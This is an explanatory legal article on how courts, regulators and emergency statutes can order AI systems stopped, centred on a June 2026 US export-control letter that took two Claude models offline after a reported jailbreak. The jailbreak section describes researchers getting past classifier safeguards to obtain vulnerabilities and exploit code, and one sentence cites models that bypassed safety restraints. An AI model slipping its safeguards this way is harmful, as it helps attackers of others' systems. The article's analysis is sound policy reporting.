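# Court injunctions, licence revocation and emergency statutes against dangerous AI

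## What a legal order to stop an AI system is, and whom it can bind

A stop order is a legally binding command to cease training, running or offering an AI system. Judges and regulators issue these orders, as do presidents under some statutes. Legislators and courts made most of the law behind them before the technology existed, for strikes, factories, reactors and foreign trade. Its use against a leading AI model is recent. On 12 June 2026 the US government barred all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic, which makes both, announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was complying by switching them off for every customer.

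The government addressed that order to a company, and could hardly have addressed it to the AI system, which is not a legal person. An AI system owns nothing, and nobody can sue, fine or imprison it. A federal lawsuit in the United States needs a summons, the document requiring a defendant to appear, and Rule 4 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out how to deliver one to each type of defendant. The current text, in the University of Iowa's *Title II. Commencing an Action; Service of Process, Pleadings, Motions, and Orders*, covers individuals, minors and incompetent persons, corporations, partnerships, unincorporated associations, and governments, but not software. Anyone who wants a model stopped must find a person or company that controls it, or a thing that it runs on.

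An in rem proceeding is a lawsuit against property, such as a server or a domain name, rather than its owner. Under Rule 4, a federal court can take jurisdiction over property when a federal statute authorises it. The court can also take jurisdiction over a defendant's assets in the district if the plaintiff has made reasonable efforts to serve the defendant there and failed. Rule 5 covers suits that begin with a seizure and name no defendant, in which the papers go to whoever had custody of the property. Someone still has to carry out the order, such as a marshal who takes away the server or a registry employee who redirects the domain.

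### Court orders, agency orders and emergency statutes

The instruments fall into three families, which differ mainly in who can start them and in when the other side gets a hearing.

| Family | Who starts it | What they must show, in outline | When the other side is heard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Court order | A plaintiff: a private party, a state or the federal government | A legal claim, and harm that money paid later would not repair | Beforehand, except for some very short orders |
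| Agency order, including suspension of a licence | The regulator | A breach of the rules or licence, or a danger of the kind its statute covers | Usually beforehand; afterwards if the order takes effect immediately |
| Emergency statute | The president or another part of the executive | A finding, or a declared emergency, of the kind the statute describes | Usually afterwards, if the target sues |

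Two court orders matter most when time is short. A temporary restraining order (TRO) keeps things as they are until a hearing, and a judge can sometimes grant one within hours. A preliminary injunction follows a hearing and lasts until the court decides the case. Judges face a difficulty in weighing a harm that is vast but unlikely, but a more basic problem is that no American court has a general power to stop something because it is dangerous. The plaintiff has to base the case on a recognised legal wrong that fits the danger.

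Florida's case against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, shows how a claim about deceptive trade practices can be used to seek a halt to frontier AI development. The state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued in June 2026 under a consumer-protection statute, alleging that the company had misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance. On 28 September, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reported that he had asked for a temporary injunction. His motion cited OpenAI's own accounts of models that bypassed safety restraints, along with complaints about children's privacy. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) said the injunction would require OpenAI to stop building new models without independent guardrails and to keep minors off ChatGPT. OpenAI would be bound by these terms only if a judge granted the motion.

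An agency can act without a plaintiff and, at the outset, without a judge. Where the law requires a licence, the regulator can suspend it and the licensee must stop. This power does not reach operators that never needed a licence. Export control partly fills that gap, because the US Commerce Department can send a company an is-informed letter, a private notice that a named export now needs a licence. The requirement can take effect the same day, so the company must stop an export that was lawful until then unless it obtains a licence.

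Emergency statutes give the executive extra powers once it makes a finding or declares an emergency. Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), the president can block dealings that involve foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The Defense Production Act of 1950 (DPA) lets the president direct industry for national defence. In practice, emergency measures overlap with agency and court action. A company may learn of an emergency measure through a letter from an agency, and if it openly defies the measure, the government will often need to go to court.

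### The first 28 days under Rule 65

Federal judges grant temporary restraining orders (TROs) and preliminary injunctions under Rule 65, which the University of Iowa's *Title VIII. Provisional and Final Remedies (Rules 64-71)* sets out in full. A preliminary injunction requires notice to the other side, but a judge may grant a TRO ex parte, on one side's evidence alone, if two conditions are met. First, specific facts, sworn in an affidavit or a verified complaint, must clearly show that immediate and irreparable injury will occur before the other side can be heard. Second, the applicant's lawyer must certify in writing what efforts they made to give notice and why the court should not require it.

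Such an order shows the date and hour of issue and lasts at most 14 days. The judge can extend it once, for good cause, by up to another 14 days. Any extension beyond 28 days in total needs the restrained party's consent. The hearing on a preliminary injunction takes priority on the court's calendar, and if the applicant does not proceed with it, the judge must dissolve the order. The restrained party can ask the judge to lift or change the order without waiting for that hearing, on two days' notice or less if the court allows.

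An applicant for a TRO must show that the harm is immediate, and waiting to file can undermine that claim. In the summer of 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked for a TRO against a Minnesota law on "nudify" apps, which produce fake nude images. It filed nearly three months after the law was signed and three days before it took effect. In a ruling quoted by Techdirt, Judge Donovan Frank refused the request because the delay "suggests that harm is not immediate". The case concerned a statute rather than an AI system, but the same reasoning would count against an attorney general who had known about a dangerous model for months before filing.

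The applicant must also give security, in an amount the judge considers proper, to cover the losses of anyone wrongfully restrained. The federal government is exempt, but a private plaintiff trying to halt a model that earns very large revenue could have to post a large bond. The order must describe the forbidden acts in reasonable detail, without referring to the complaint or another document. An order to "stop serving this model to the public" would easily meet that standard, while one to "stop unsafe development" would probably be too vague.

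### Who has to obey

Under Rule 65(d)(2), a federal injunction binds only the parties; their officers, agents, servants, employees and attorneys; and other people "in active concert or participation" with any of these. Each must have actual notice of the order to be bound.

In *Regal Knitwear Co. v. National Labor Relations Board*, Justice Jackson (1945) explained for the Supreme Court why the last group is included. Defendants must not be able to defeat an order by getting others to do the forbidden thing for them, but a court may not punish people who act independently and whose rights no court has judged. The case concerned the words "successors and assigns" in a labour order, which Jackson said added little. Whether a successor is in contempt depends on its relations with the defendant and its behaviour. A developer under a stop order could not escape it by moving its model to a new company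 that was the old one in disguise. A genuine buyer with no part in any evasion would have a better argument that the order did not bind it.

An order against a defendant may also bind the firms that supply its hosting, connections and computing power. In 2015 record companies sued Vita Tkach and ten unnamed defendants, whom they accused of running a copycat version of Grooveshark, a music site that the courts had already shut. They served the resulting TRO on CloudFlare, whose servers directed visitors to the site. CloudFlare argued that its service was passive and automatic, and that the site would survive without it. In *Arista Records, LLC v. Tkach*, District Judge Nathan (2015) rejected both arguments, because CloudFlare knew of the order and had afterwards let an anonymous user set up a new Grooveshark domain on its system. She also held that CloudFlare's motives and the chance that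 another supplier would replace it were irrelevant.

The appeals court in FindLaw's *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010) had reached the opposite result on different facts. The operators of a website carrying defamatory posts had done nothing relevant after the injunction was issued, and the court refused to order them under Rule 65 to take the posts down. Together, the two decisions suggest that a cloud company would risk contempt if it kept renting chips to an enjoined developer after receiving the order, while a firm that had sold the developer its chips a year earlier would probably be safe.

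### Jurisdiction, service and contempt

A court can command a defendant only if it has personal jurisdiction, meaning power over that person or company, which depends on the defendant's ties to the place. This is rarely in doubt for a company based in the state where the court sits. If a foreign company is beyond the reach of every state's courts, Rule 4 still allows a federal court to exercise jurisdiction over it on a federal claim, as long as the Constitution permits.

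The plaintiff must also serve the papers. If the defendant is abroad, the plaintiff must use an agreed channel where one exists, such as the Hague Service Convention, a treaty on delivering court documents. If there is none, the plaintiff can follow the foreign country's own law or its authorities' directions, and the judge can approve any other method that no international agreement prohibits. Service abroad can be slow, and Rule 4's usual 90-day deadline does not apply to it. Serving a local subsidiary instead can be faster. California, Illinois and Massachusetts allow service on an affiliated company when that will give the foreign defendant adequate notice, according to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *A Primer on Service of Process*.

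Notice of an injunction can be less formal than service of a summons. Rule 65 allows notice "by personal service or otherwise", and an email can be enough. But notice does not give the court power over a stranger in another country.

Courts enforce these orders through contempt of court. The United States Code's *Power of court* (2021) lets federal judges punish disobedience to a lawful order with a fine, imprisonment or both. Civil contempt is meant to make someone comply, so the judge jails them until they do or fines them for each day they do not. Criminal contempt punishes past disobedience with a fixed penalty, which stands even if the person later complies.

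The distinction affects how a court should word a stop order. During a miners' strike in 1989, a Virginia judge announced fines of $20,000 for each non-violent breach of an injunction and $100,000 for each violent one. Fines for more than 400 violations came to over $64 million. The judge called them civil, but the Supreme Court held that the $52 million still in dispute was criminal and that the union was entitled to a jury trial. Justice Blackmun (1994), in *Mine Workers v. Bagwell*, reasoned that the judge had been policing "an entire code of conduct", with serious fixed fines for widespread violations out of court. Daily fines suit an order to switch off one named model, because it commands a single act. An order that lets training continue under dozens of safety conditions looks much more like the Virginia injunction, and heavy fines for breaking it could require a jury trial first.

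If a party refuses to perform a specific act that a judgment requires, the court can go beyond fines and, under Rule 70, appoint someone else to do it at that party's expense. In principle that could be an engineer with access to the data centre. Even within the country, a marshal can enforce a civil-contempt commitment in any federal district only if the injunction enforces federal law. Otherwise, the marshal can enforce it only in the state where it was issued or within 100 miles of the place of issue.

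### Four situations

An order to stop an AI system is easiest to enforce when a known domestic company holds the model. The company has an address where papers can be served, officers whom a judge can jail and assets to pay fines from. The argument will be about whether the law and evidence justify an order.

A court may formally have jurisdiction over **a service run by a known foreign company** but no means of enforcing an order against it. If the company has no staff, property or bank account in the country, contempt is a weak threat. The practical substitute is an intermediary order, which requires a third party such as an internet provider or app store to cut the service off.

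**Open weights already copied** are harder still. Open weights are a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to download and run. A similar dispute arose in 2000 over a much smaller file. Two programmers published code that defeated Cyber Patrol, a program for blocking websites, and gave everyone permission to copy it. Cyber Patrol's owners sued on 15 March and obtained a temporary restraining order (TRO) two days later, but other people had already posted copies on mirror sites. The owners emailed the order to those people. Three of them promptly took the code down, then tried to appeal against the permanent injunction that followed.

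Judge Selya (2000), in *Microsystems Software, Inc. v. Scandinavia Online AB*, dismissed the three copiers' appeal because they had never joined the case. He restated the rule that an injunction does not bind a non-party who has acted independently, but he did not decide whether these three had. The trial judge had found that many of the copiers meant to prevent him from giving meaningful relief. *Microsystems* leaves open whether copying for that purpose, with the publisher's standing permission, counts as acting in concert, and a court would face the same question over a model's weights.

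The last case is **software running with no known operator**. A plaintiff can sue defendants whose names are not yet known, in what is called a John Doe proceeding, and use the order against their suppliers. The record companies in *Arista* did this for ten of their eleven defendants. Namecheap, the registrar for the copycat site's first two domains, disabled them. The operators registered a third domain through Dynadot, which also disabled it, and then a fourth through a registrar in Switzerland. Anonymous users opened the CloudFlare accounts for the third and fourth domains. Each of those moves depended on a company that a plaintiff could name and serve. Software spread across machines with unknown owners would depend on fewer such companies, or none.

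### Speed, persons bound and reach

Three questions apply to any stop order: how fast did it work, whom did it bind, and could it reach an operator who was abroad, anonymous or absent? The last two are easy to confuse, but they can have different answers. An order can legally bind a foreign company without affecting it in practice, and it can take an anonymous operator's site offline through a registrar without anyone learning who the operator is.

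Speed also involves two intervals. The first runs from the danger to the order and includes noticing the problem, gathering evidence and finding a legal claim. The second runs from the order to compliance. Florida's attorney general took more than three months to get from a complaint to a motion for an injunction. In *Arista*, the record companies had their TRO within a day of suing, but Nathan did not confirm that it bound CloudFlare until 3 June, 20 days after they had served it on the company. The second interval can be very short when a known company chooses to obey. Anthropic received the June 2026 directive at 5:21pm Eastern time, and by 12:25 the next morning *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) had reported that both models were off.

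## The June 2026 export-control order that took two Claude models offline

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. Both used the same underlying model, as the company later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, a skill equally useful for attacking and defending computer systems, so Anthropic offered it in two forms. Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers, smaller AI systems that check each exchange and block requests that look like hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's defensive cybersecurity programme.

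Anthropic had told officials several times that the release was coming, and they had not objected, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon, which is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, called administration officials about a report by Amazon researchers. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards, that got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and write code showing how to exploit one of them. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review the problem, and the agency replied that it believed someone could remove Fable 5's guardrails, according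 to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House* (2026).

Most of what is known about the next day comes from unnamed people on one side or the other. Officials spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1pm Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a "national security threat" that it did not describe. The government made this demand by phone, without a legal instrument, and the models stayed up.

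The binding letter arrived at 5:21pm. Anthropic complied in less than five hours, and users had lost access to Fable 5 by about 10pm, about a day after Amazon's call. The letter gave no notice period, so the 90 minutes given in the earlier call were the only warning with a deadline.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, addressed the letter to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company needed a licence "until further notice" to export or transfer either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the copy quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for breaches, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

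### How a licence requirement became a worldwide shutdown

Lutnick acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main US statute on exports of "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The Commerce Department applies it through the Export Administration Regulations, which its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. Unlike IEEPA, the Act does not require the president to declare an emergency first. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes that the Act has no expiry date, unlike earlier export-control statutes.

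Exporters normally check published rules about the item, the customer and the intended use to learn whether they need a licence. Lutnick instead used an is-informed letter, which let him skip the public notice and comment period that usually precedes a new regulation. No earlier letter of this kind was known to cover every foreign person in the world. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, Commerce had sent such letters fairly regularly to firms selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually about specific customers and often ahead of a public restriction.

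Lutnick cited two legal grounds, which the law firm Mayer Brown sets out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Act on emerging and foundational technologies "essential to the national security". The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

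Neither fits well. The first, section 4817 in the U.S. Code, allows interim controls "by informing a person that a license is required", but only for technology that the government has already identified through an interagency process that must include a notice and comment period. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from licence applications (S&P Global, 2026). That is a fair answer for the military-intelligence regulation but a weaker one for section 4817, where the missing step is the identification of the technology.

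Under the same section, the secretary must also take account of which countries face export restrictions and who the likely end users are. An order that treated Canada and China alike is equally hard to reconcile with that requirement and with a regulation written for a short list of countries.

The letter applied to people inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule. Under that rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. Showing a controlled design to an engineer from Brazil in San Francisco, for example, counts as an export to Brazil. US citizens and lawful permanent residents are not "foreign persons", so a green-card holder could still have used Fable 5 lawfully. Manufacturers usually comply with the rule by checking the immigration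 status of employees who handle controlled designs.

Anthropic could not do the same for its customers, because it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would have shut out most people abroad, but not a French student in Boston, and serving each such user could have been a separate violation. With several weeks' notice, the company might have built an identity check, or kept the models running for business customers who could vouch for their staff. But the order took effect immediately, so the only sure way to obey it that evening was to switch both models off for everyone.

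### Eighteen days of negotiation

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on 15 June, and the two sides spoke almost daily after that. On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Under this letter, Anthropic no longer needed a licence to give Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex and their foreign employees, or to its own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order.

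The version with fewer safeguards came back first. That makes sense if the government wanted to control who used the model, because it could vet a list of organisations but not the public. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

On 30 June he withdrew the controls altogether. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he said BIS had evaluated the diversion risks "now presented" by the two models. Users worldwide regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July.

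As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", according to a copy of the letter that Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman described for Reuters.

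Anthropic also trained a new classifier that, by its own figures, blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but raises more false alarms during ordinary coding. The company promised government testers earlier access to its most capable models and to their safeguards, along with a "significant" allocation of computing power.

The export-control order on two existing models had thus led to commitments about future models. Ten days before that order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for showing new models to the government before release. After 30 June, Anthropic's cooperation was barely voluntary, since Lutnick could respond to a lapse by sending another letter.

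OpenAI announced on 26 June that it had limited its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners at the government's request. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the executive order's path. The day after the shutdown, a person familiar with the matter had told Axios, "This is a de-facto licensing regime."

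### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

Both sides accept that Amazon's researchers got past some of Fable 5's safeguards. They disagree about how much that would have helped an attacker and how Anthropic behaved when officials raised it.

David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser, gave the fullest public version of the government's case. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had demonstrated the jailbreak, that the administration asked Anthropic to fix it or pull the model, and that Amodei refused. He described the result as the "operability of a cyber weapon". IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* quotes a senior White House official who called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* quotes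 another official who blamed the company's "recklessness". On this account, Anthropic could have avoided the order by fixing the jailbreak or pausing the model on Friday afternoon.

A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything, and that the first call contained no details, only the request to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. The two versions conflict less than they seem to. A company cannot fix a flaw in 90 minutes without a description of it, and an official who has just heard from the National Security Agency may see questions about the evidence as stalling.

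Anthropic has published more on the technical question than the government has. It reran the tasks in Amazon's report on other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, identified the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including the much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Katie Moussouris, the chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response "seems way out of line" with the report's contents, because the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders ask every day. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions.

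Anthropic ran those comparisons itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but it was right to ask what the jailbreak gave an attacker that other tools did not. The National Security Agency's reported finding was that the guardrails could be removed, which leaves open how much harm would follow.

If Anthropic is right, the shutdown denied attackers very little and took a good tool away from defenders. But officials could not have known that on the Friday evening. They had a day-old report and an intelligence agency's warning about a model that Anthropic considers better at hacking than all but the most skilled human experts. On that evidence, a halt of a few days while someone ran the comparison seems defensible. Keeping Fable 5 offline until the end of June is harder to justify unless the government had evidence it has not released. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation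 of the risks", and pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within Commerce, as the place where such assessments happen. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong".

Officials also gave more than one reason for the order. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had hardened its own security systems (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* described a worry that China might copy the model. Lutnick's letter justified the order by the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence. A better classifier would address the complaint about the jailbreak, but it would not harden a government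 network. It was hard to tell from the outside what Anthropic had to do to get its models back online.

### Is access to a hosted model an export?

When someone uses Fable 5, they send text to a server and receive text in return, but the model's weights stay on the server. The largest legal question about the order was whether this counts as exporting anything. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) separates three things that Commerce might have meant to control: the weights, the dangerous content that the model can produce, and any use of the running model.

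Export law fits the model weights best, because they are the technology itself. But a control on weights would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, and the company might need some of them to repair the safeguards. It would not affect ordinary customers, who never receive the weights.

The argument about the content of the models' outputs is more inventive. The regulations define technology to include information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyberattacks. Detailed instructions for an attack could therefore count as technology, and sending them to a user abroad could count as exporting them. The problem, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, is that Lutnick's letter, which named the two models, did not mention individual outputs or specify which controlled items they would help anyone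 build. Dangerous outputs by themselves would not justify cutting off every foreign user, including those making harmless requests. As Rozenshtein says, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous outputs, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could.

The remaining argument is that access is itself an export, and the government's own past statements count against it. BIS said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user doesn't receive the technology or source code behind it. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. In a 2016 rule, BIS added that merely potential access to technology is not a "release" of it, because nothing is revealed. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would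 bring remote access under export control. The bill was still pending when Lutnick withdrew the order. Mayer Brown reads it as a sign that BIS lacks the power, but the bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to settle a doubt.

The government's best reply is that distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers, can yield something close to the model itself, so giving access begins to look like handing over the technology. Anthropic has itself complained of Chinese laboratories doing this. The Harvard essay responds by comparing a chatbot's answers to object code, the version of a program that a machine runs. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and read, but not object code, even though an engineer can, with effort, reconstruct source code from it. The essay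 argues that the possibility of reconstructing a model from its answers should likewise not make those answers a controlled release.

The analogy is imperfect, because an automated distillation campaign may be much easier than decompiling a large program. But that is mainly a reason for Congress to change the rule. The challengers had the better case against a blanket ban on access under the text as it stood in June and BIS's own reading of it.

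They also had a weaker argument, based on the regulations' exemption for published software. The Harvard essay suggests that Fable 5 might qualify because so many people could use it, but this is hard to reconcile with the claim that customers never receive the model.

### What a judge could have reviewed

A company that thinks a federal agency has treated it unreasonably usually sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside decisions that are arbitrary or ignore the evidence. Congress has ruled out such suits for export controls. Section 4821 in the U.S. Code exempts the department's functions under the 2018 Act from the general rules on rulemaking and agency hearings, and from the whole chapter on judicial review. The two exceptions concern proceedings to impose penalties.

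This ruled out the lawsuit that most closely matched Anthropic's complaint. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak, which gave attackers nothing new, did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. A judge could ordinarily hear such an argument about evidence and proportion.

Two narrower claims generally survive an exclusion of this kind: that the government violated the Constitution, and that an official acted wholly outside the statute. Anthropic's separate fight with the Pentagon shows that a constitutional claim can succeed, though slowly. The department designated the company a supply-chain risk in February, and a judge struck the designation down only in late August, as reported in Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026). Courts make the second claim hard to establish. A dispute over whether access is an export would fit it, because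 that dispute concerns the limits of the power and not the wisdom of using it. A company could also ignore the letter and argue its case when Commerce tried to punish it, but its executives would risk prison if it lost.

Legion LegalTech, a US company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June and asked the judge to vacate the order, arguing that Commerce had exceeded its authority under the 2018 Act. According to The Next Web (2026), it also signalled that it would seek an injunction.

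Legion also relied on IEEPA, particularly its protection for "informational materials" such as books and films. Lutnick had not invoked IEEPA, but the protection may still apply, at least to a control that rests on section 4817, one of his two grounds. That section forbids Commerce to use it against technology described in section 1702(b) of the same title, which contains IEEPA's exemptions. The Harvard essay, however, describes the protection as a limit that the export regulations lack. A judge would also have had to decide whether a language model, or its answers, are informational materials. Commerce withdrew the order a week after Legion sued, which left almost nothing for an injunction to stop.

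### A blocking power without published standards

In its statement on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic said that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and that this order did not meet that description. Days earlier, Amodei had called for a blocking power in an essay, on condition that it rest on third-party assessment and include protection against favouritism.

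Rozenshtein reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. Writing three days after the shutdown, before the letter was public, he judged the authority for the order at least plausible and much sounder than that for the Pentagon's attempt to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He was troubled that Commerce had acted without standards, on disputed facts and amid personal quarrels. He concluded that if Washington wants to switch frontier models on and off, Congress has to write the criteria and the procedure.

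Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for some of those criteria in a letter of 18 June, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked whether the worrying capability was unique to Anthropic's models, whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and who could restore access and on what grounds. It is striking that members of Congress had to ask such basic questions about a stop order six days after he had issued it.

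Others objected to how the government had acted. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach "volatile" and said it undercut safety and governance worldwide. OpenAI, which might have gained from its rival's trouble, wrote in a blog post that government control of access should not become "the long-term default", as quoted in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon* (2026).

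Some critics suspected retaliation. Commerce had sent no similar letter to Anthropic's competitors, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. Sacks denied any connection with the earlier disputes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump adviser David Sacks says Anthropic refused to fix Fable 5 jailbreak*. An administration official gave Axios a neutral explanation, that no other model had reached the level of Mythos. That may be true, but there was no published threshold against which anyone outside the government could check it.

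One argument for the private letter is that Commerce could issue it within a day of learning about the problem, faster than any rulemaking could. Another is that a detailed public explanation of a jailbreak might teach people how to use it. Kessler told the committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". His argument supports keeping the details from the public, but it does much less to explain why Lutnick's letter withheld them from Anthropic, the only party able to fix the flaw.

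### What the order did not touch

Americans at home remained legally free to use both models, but they lost access because Anthropic could not tell them apart from other users. Americans abroad did not have the same legal freedom, because Lutnick had restricted exports to every destination as well as to every foreign person.

The reported text of the order also did not require Anthropic to delete the models' weights, stop training or keep its American employees from using the models internally. This is partly why Fable 5 could return a day after the controls ended. Cutting off access is enough when the danger comes from outside users, but a government worried about what a model might do inside the company that built it would need different terms.

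Rival models and Anthropic's older ones also stayed available, including several that had matched Fable 5 on the tasks in Amazon's report. Lutnick's letter affected users in every country only because the supplier was an American company that he could threaten with penalties. Isaac Harris, who directs the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit working on AI and national security, told Thomas and colleagues that there was "still a question mark" over how the administration would handle equally dangerous Chinese models in the American market. Export licences govern what leaves the United States, so BIS could not use them to stop a Chinese company from offering its model to Americans.

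## The Defense Production Act and the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026, less than four months before the export-control order, the US government threatened to force Anthropic to supply its AI on terms the company opposed. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, wanted the military to be free to use Claude for "all lawful uses". On 24 February he gave Dario Amodei until 5pm on the 27th to agree. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from government work, or he might invoke the DPA to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. Judge Rita Lin recounts both threats in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

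Hegseth carried out the first threat but did not invoke the DPA. The Act is still relevant to stop orders because President Trump later named it among the laws that he said already let the government restrain dangerous AI. Congress passed it during the Korean War to ensure that industry supplied the military, and no president has tried to use it to shut down an AI system.

### What the Act lets a president do

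The Act began with seven titles. Congress renewed three of them in 1953 and let the others lapse, including a power to requisition property, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense.

**Title I** contains the Act's main powers to compel companies. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, explains that the government routinely uses priority orders, which move its contracts to the front of a supplier's queue. Its rarer powers are to require a company to accept a contract and to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" among users. The president must consider the order necessary or appropriate to promote the national defence, a term that now covers emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, criticises this "ever-expanding definition".

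Wilfully disobeying a Title I order is a crime, punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would do little to deter a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives. The government can also ask a federal court for an injunction. A company that obeys is protected against damages claims, which would help a cloud provider ordered to break a contract with an AI developer.

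**Title III** lets the government offer companies loans, purchases and other financial incentives. The president must generally determine that the item is essential to national defence and that industry would not supply it in time without help. CBS News' *Trump to use the Defense Production Act* reported that the administration turned to this funding in October 2026 to raise fuel output. A company can decline the money without penalty, so the government cannot use Title III to make it stop anything.

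**Title VII** lets the government demand information, by subpoena if necessary, once it has defined the purpose of the inquiry and checked that no other agency has adequate data. President Biden used this power in Executive Order 14110 in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, their model weights and the results of tests in which people tried to provoke dangerous behaviour. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports could have alerted officials to a dangerous model, but officials would have needed another power to halt it.

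The same title provides for voluntary agreements, which give competitors a defence against antitrust claims when they cooperate under government supervision. The president must first find that conditions exist that may directly threaten the national defence. Michael Cadenazzi, a senior Pentagon official, said such agreements would let suppliers "communicate and work together, essentially collude" on shortages (Roque, 2026, *Pentagon aims to sidestep potential 'collusion' through Defense Production Act*). AI developers might use such an agreement to pause together, but the government could not force them to join.

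### Could an allocation order halt a model?

The best argument for a halt rests on the allocation power. Training or running a frontier model takes many chips in data centres, and these fall fairly easily within the "materials, services, and facilities" that the president may allocate "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary. During the Korean War the government rationed copper and aluminium between military and civilian production, and a civilian manufacturer that got no copper could not make goods that needed it. By the same reasoning, a president could direct a cloud company to give a cluster of chips to defence work and none to a particular training run.

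The Commerce Department's regulations support this argument, since they describe allocation directives that can require a company to stop or reduce production of an item, or prohibit it from using a facility. A government with enough money might even be able to use priority orders instead, by buying so much computing time that none was left for the dangerous model.

An allocation order could also stop an unidentified operator, because the government would address it to the owner of the data centre, who could cut off even an anonymous or foreign customer. This would not work for computers abroad unless an American company controlled them.

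Allocation presupposes a competing use. Moving chips from a chatbot to a missile-defence programme is allocation in the ordinary sense, but leaving them idle because the chatbot is dangerous looks more like a ban. The government could reply that national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, and that a model capable of attacking power grids should get no chips at all. The statute can be read that way, but the regulations reserve allocation for cases where supply is too short to meet defence needs through priority orders, or where priority orders would severely disrupt the economy.

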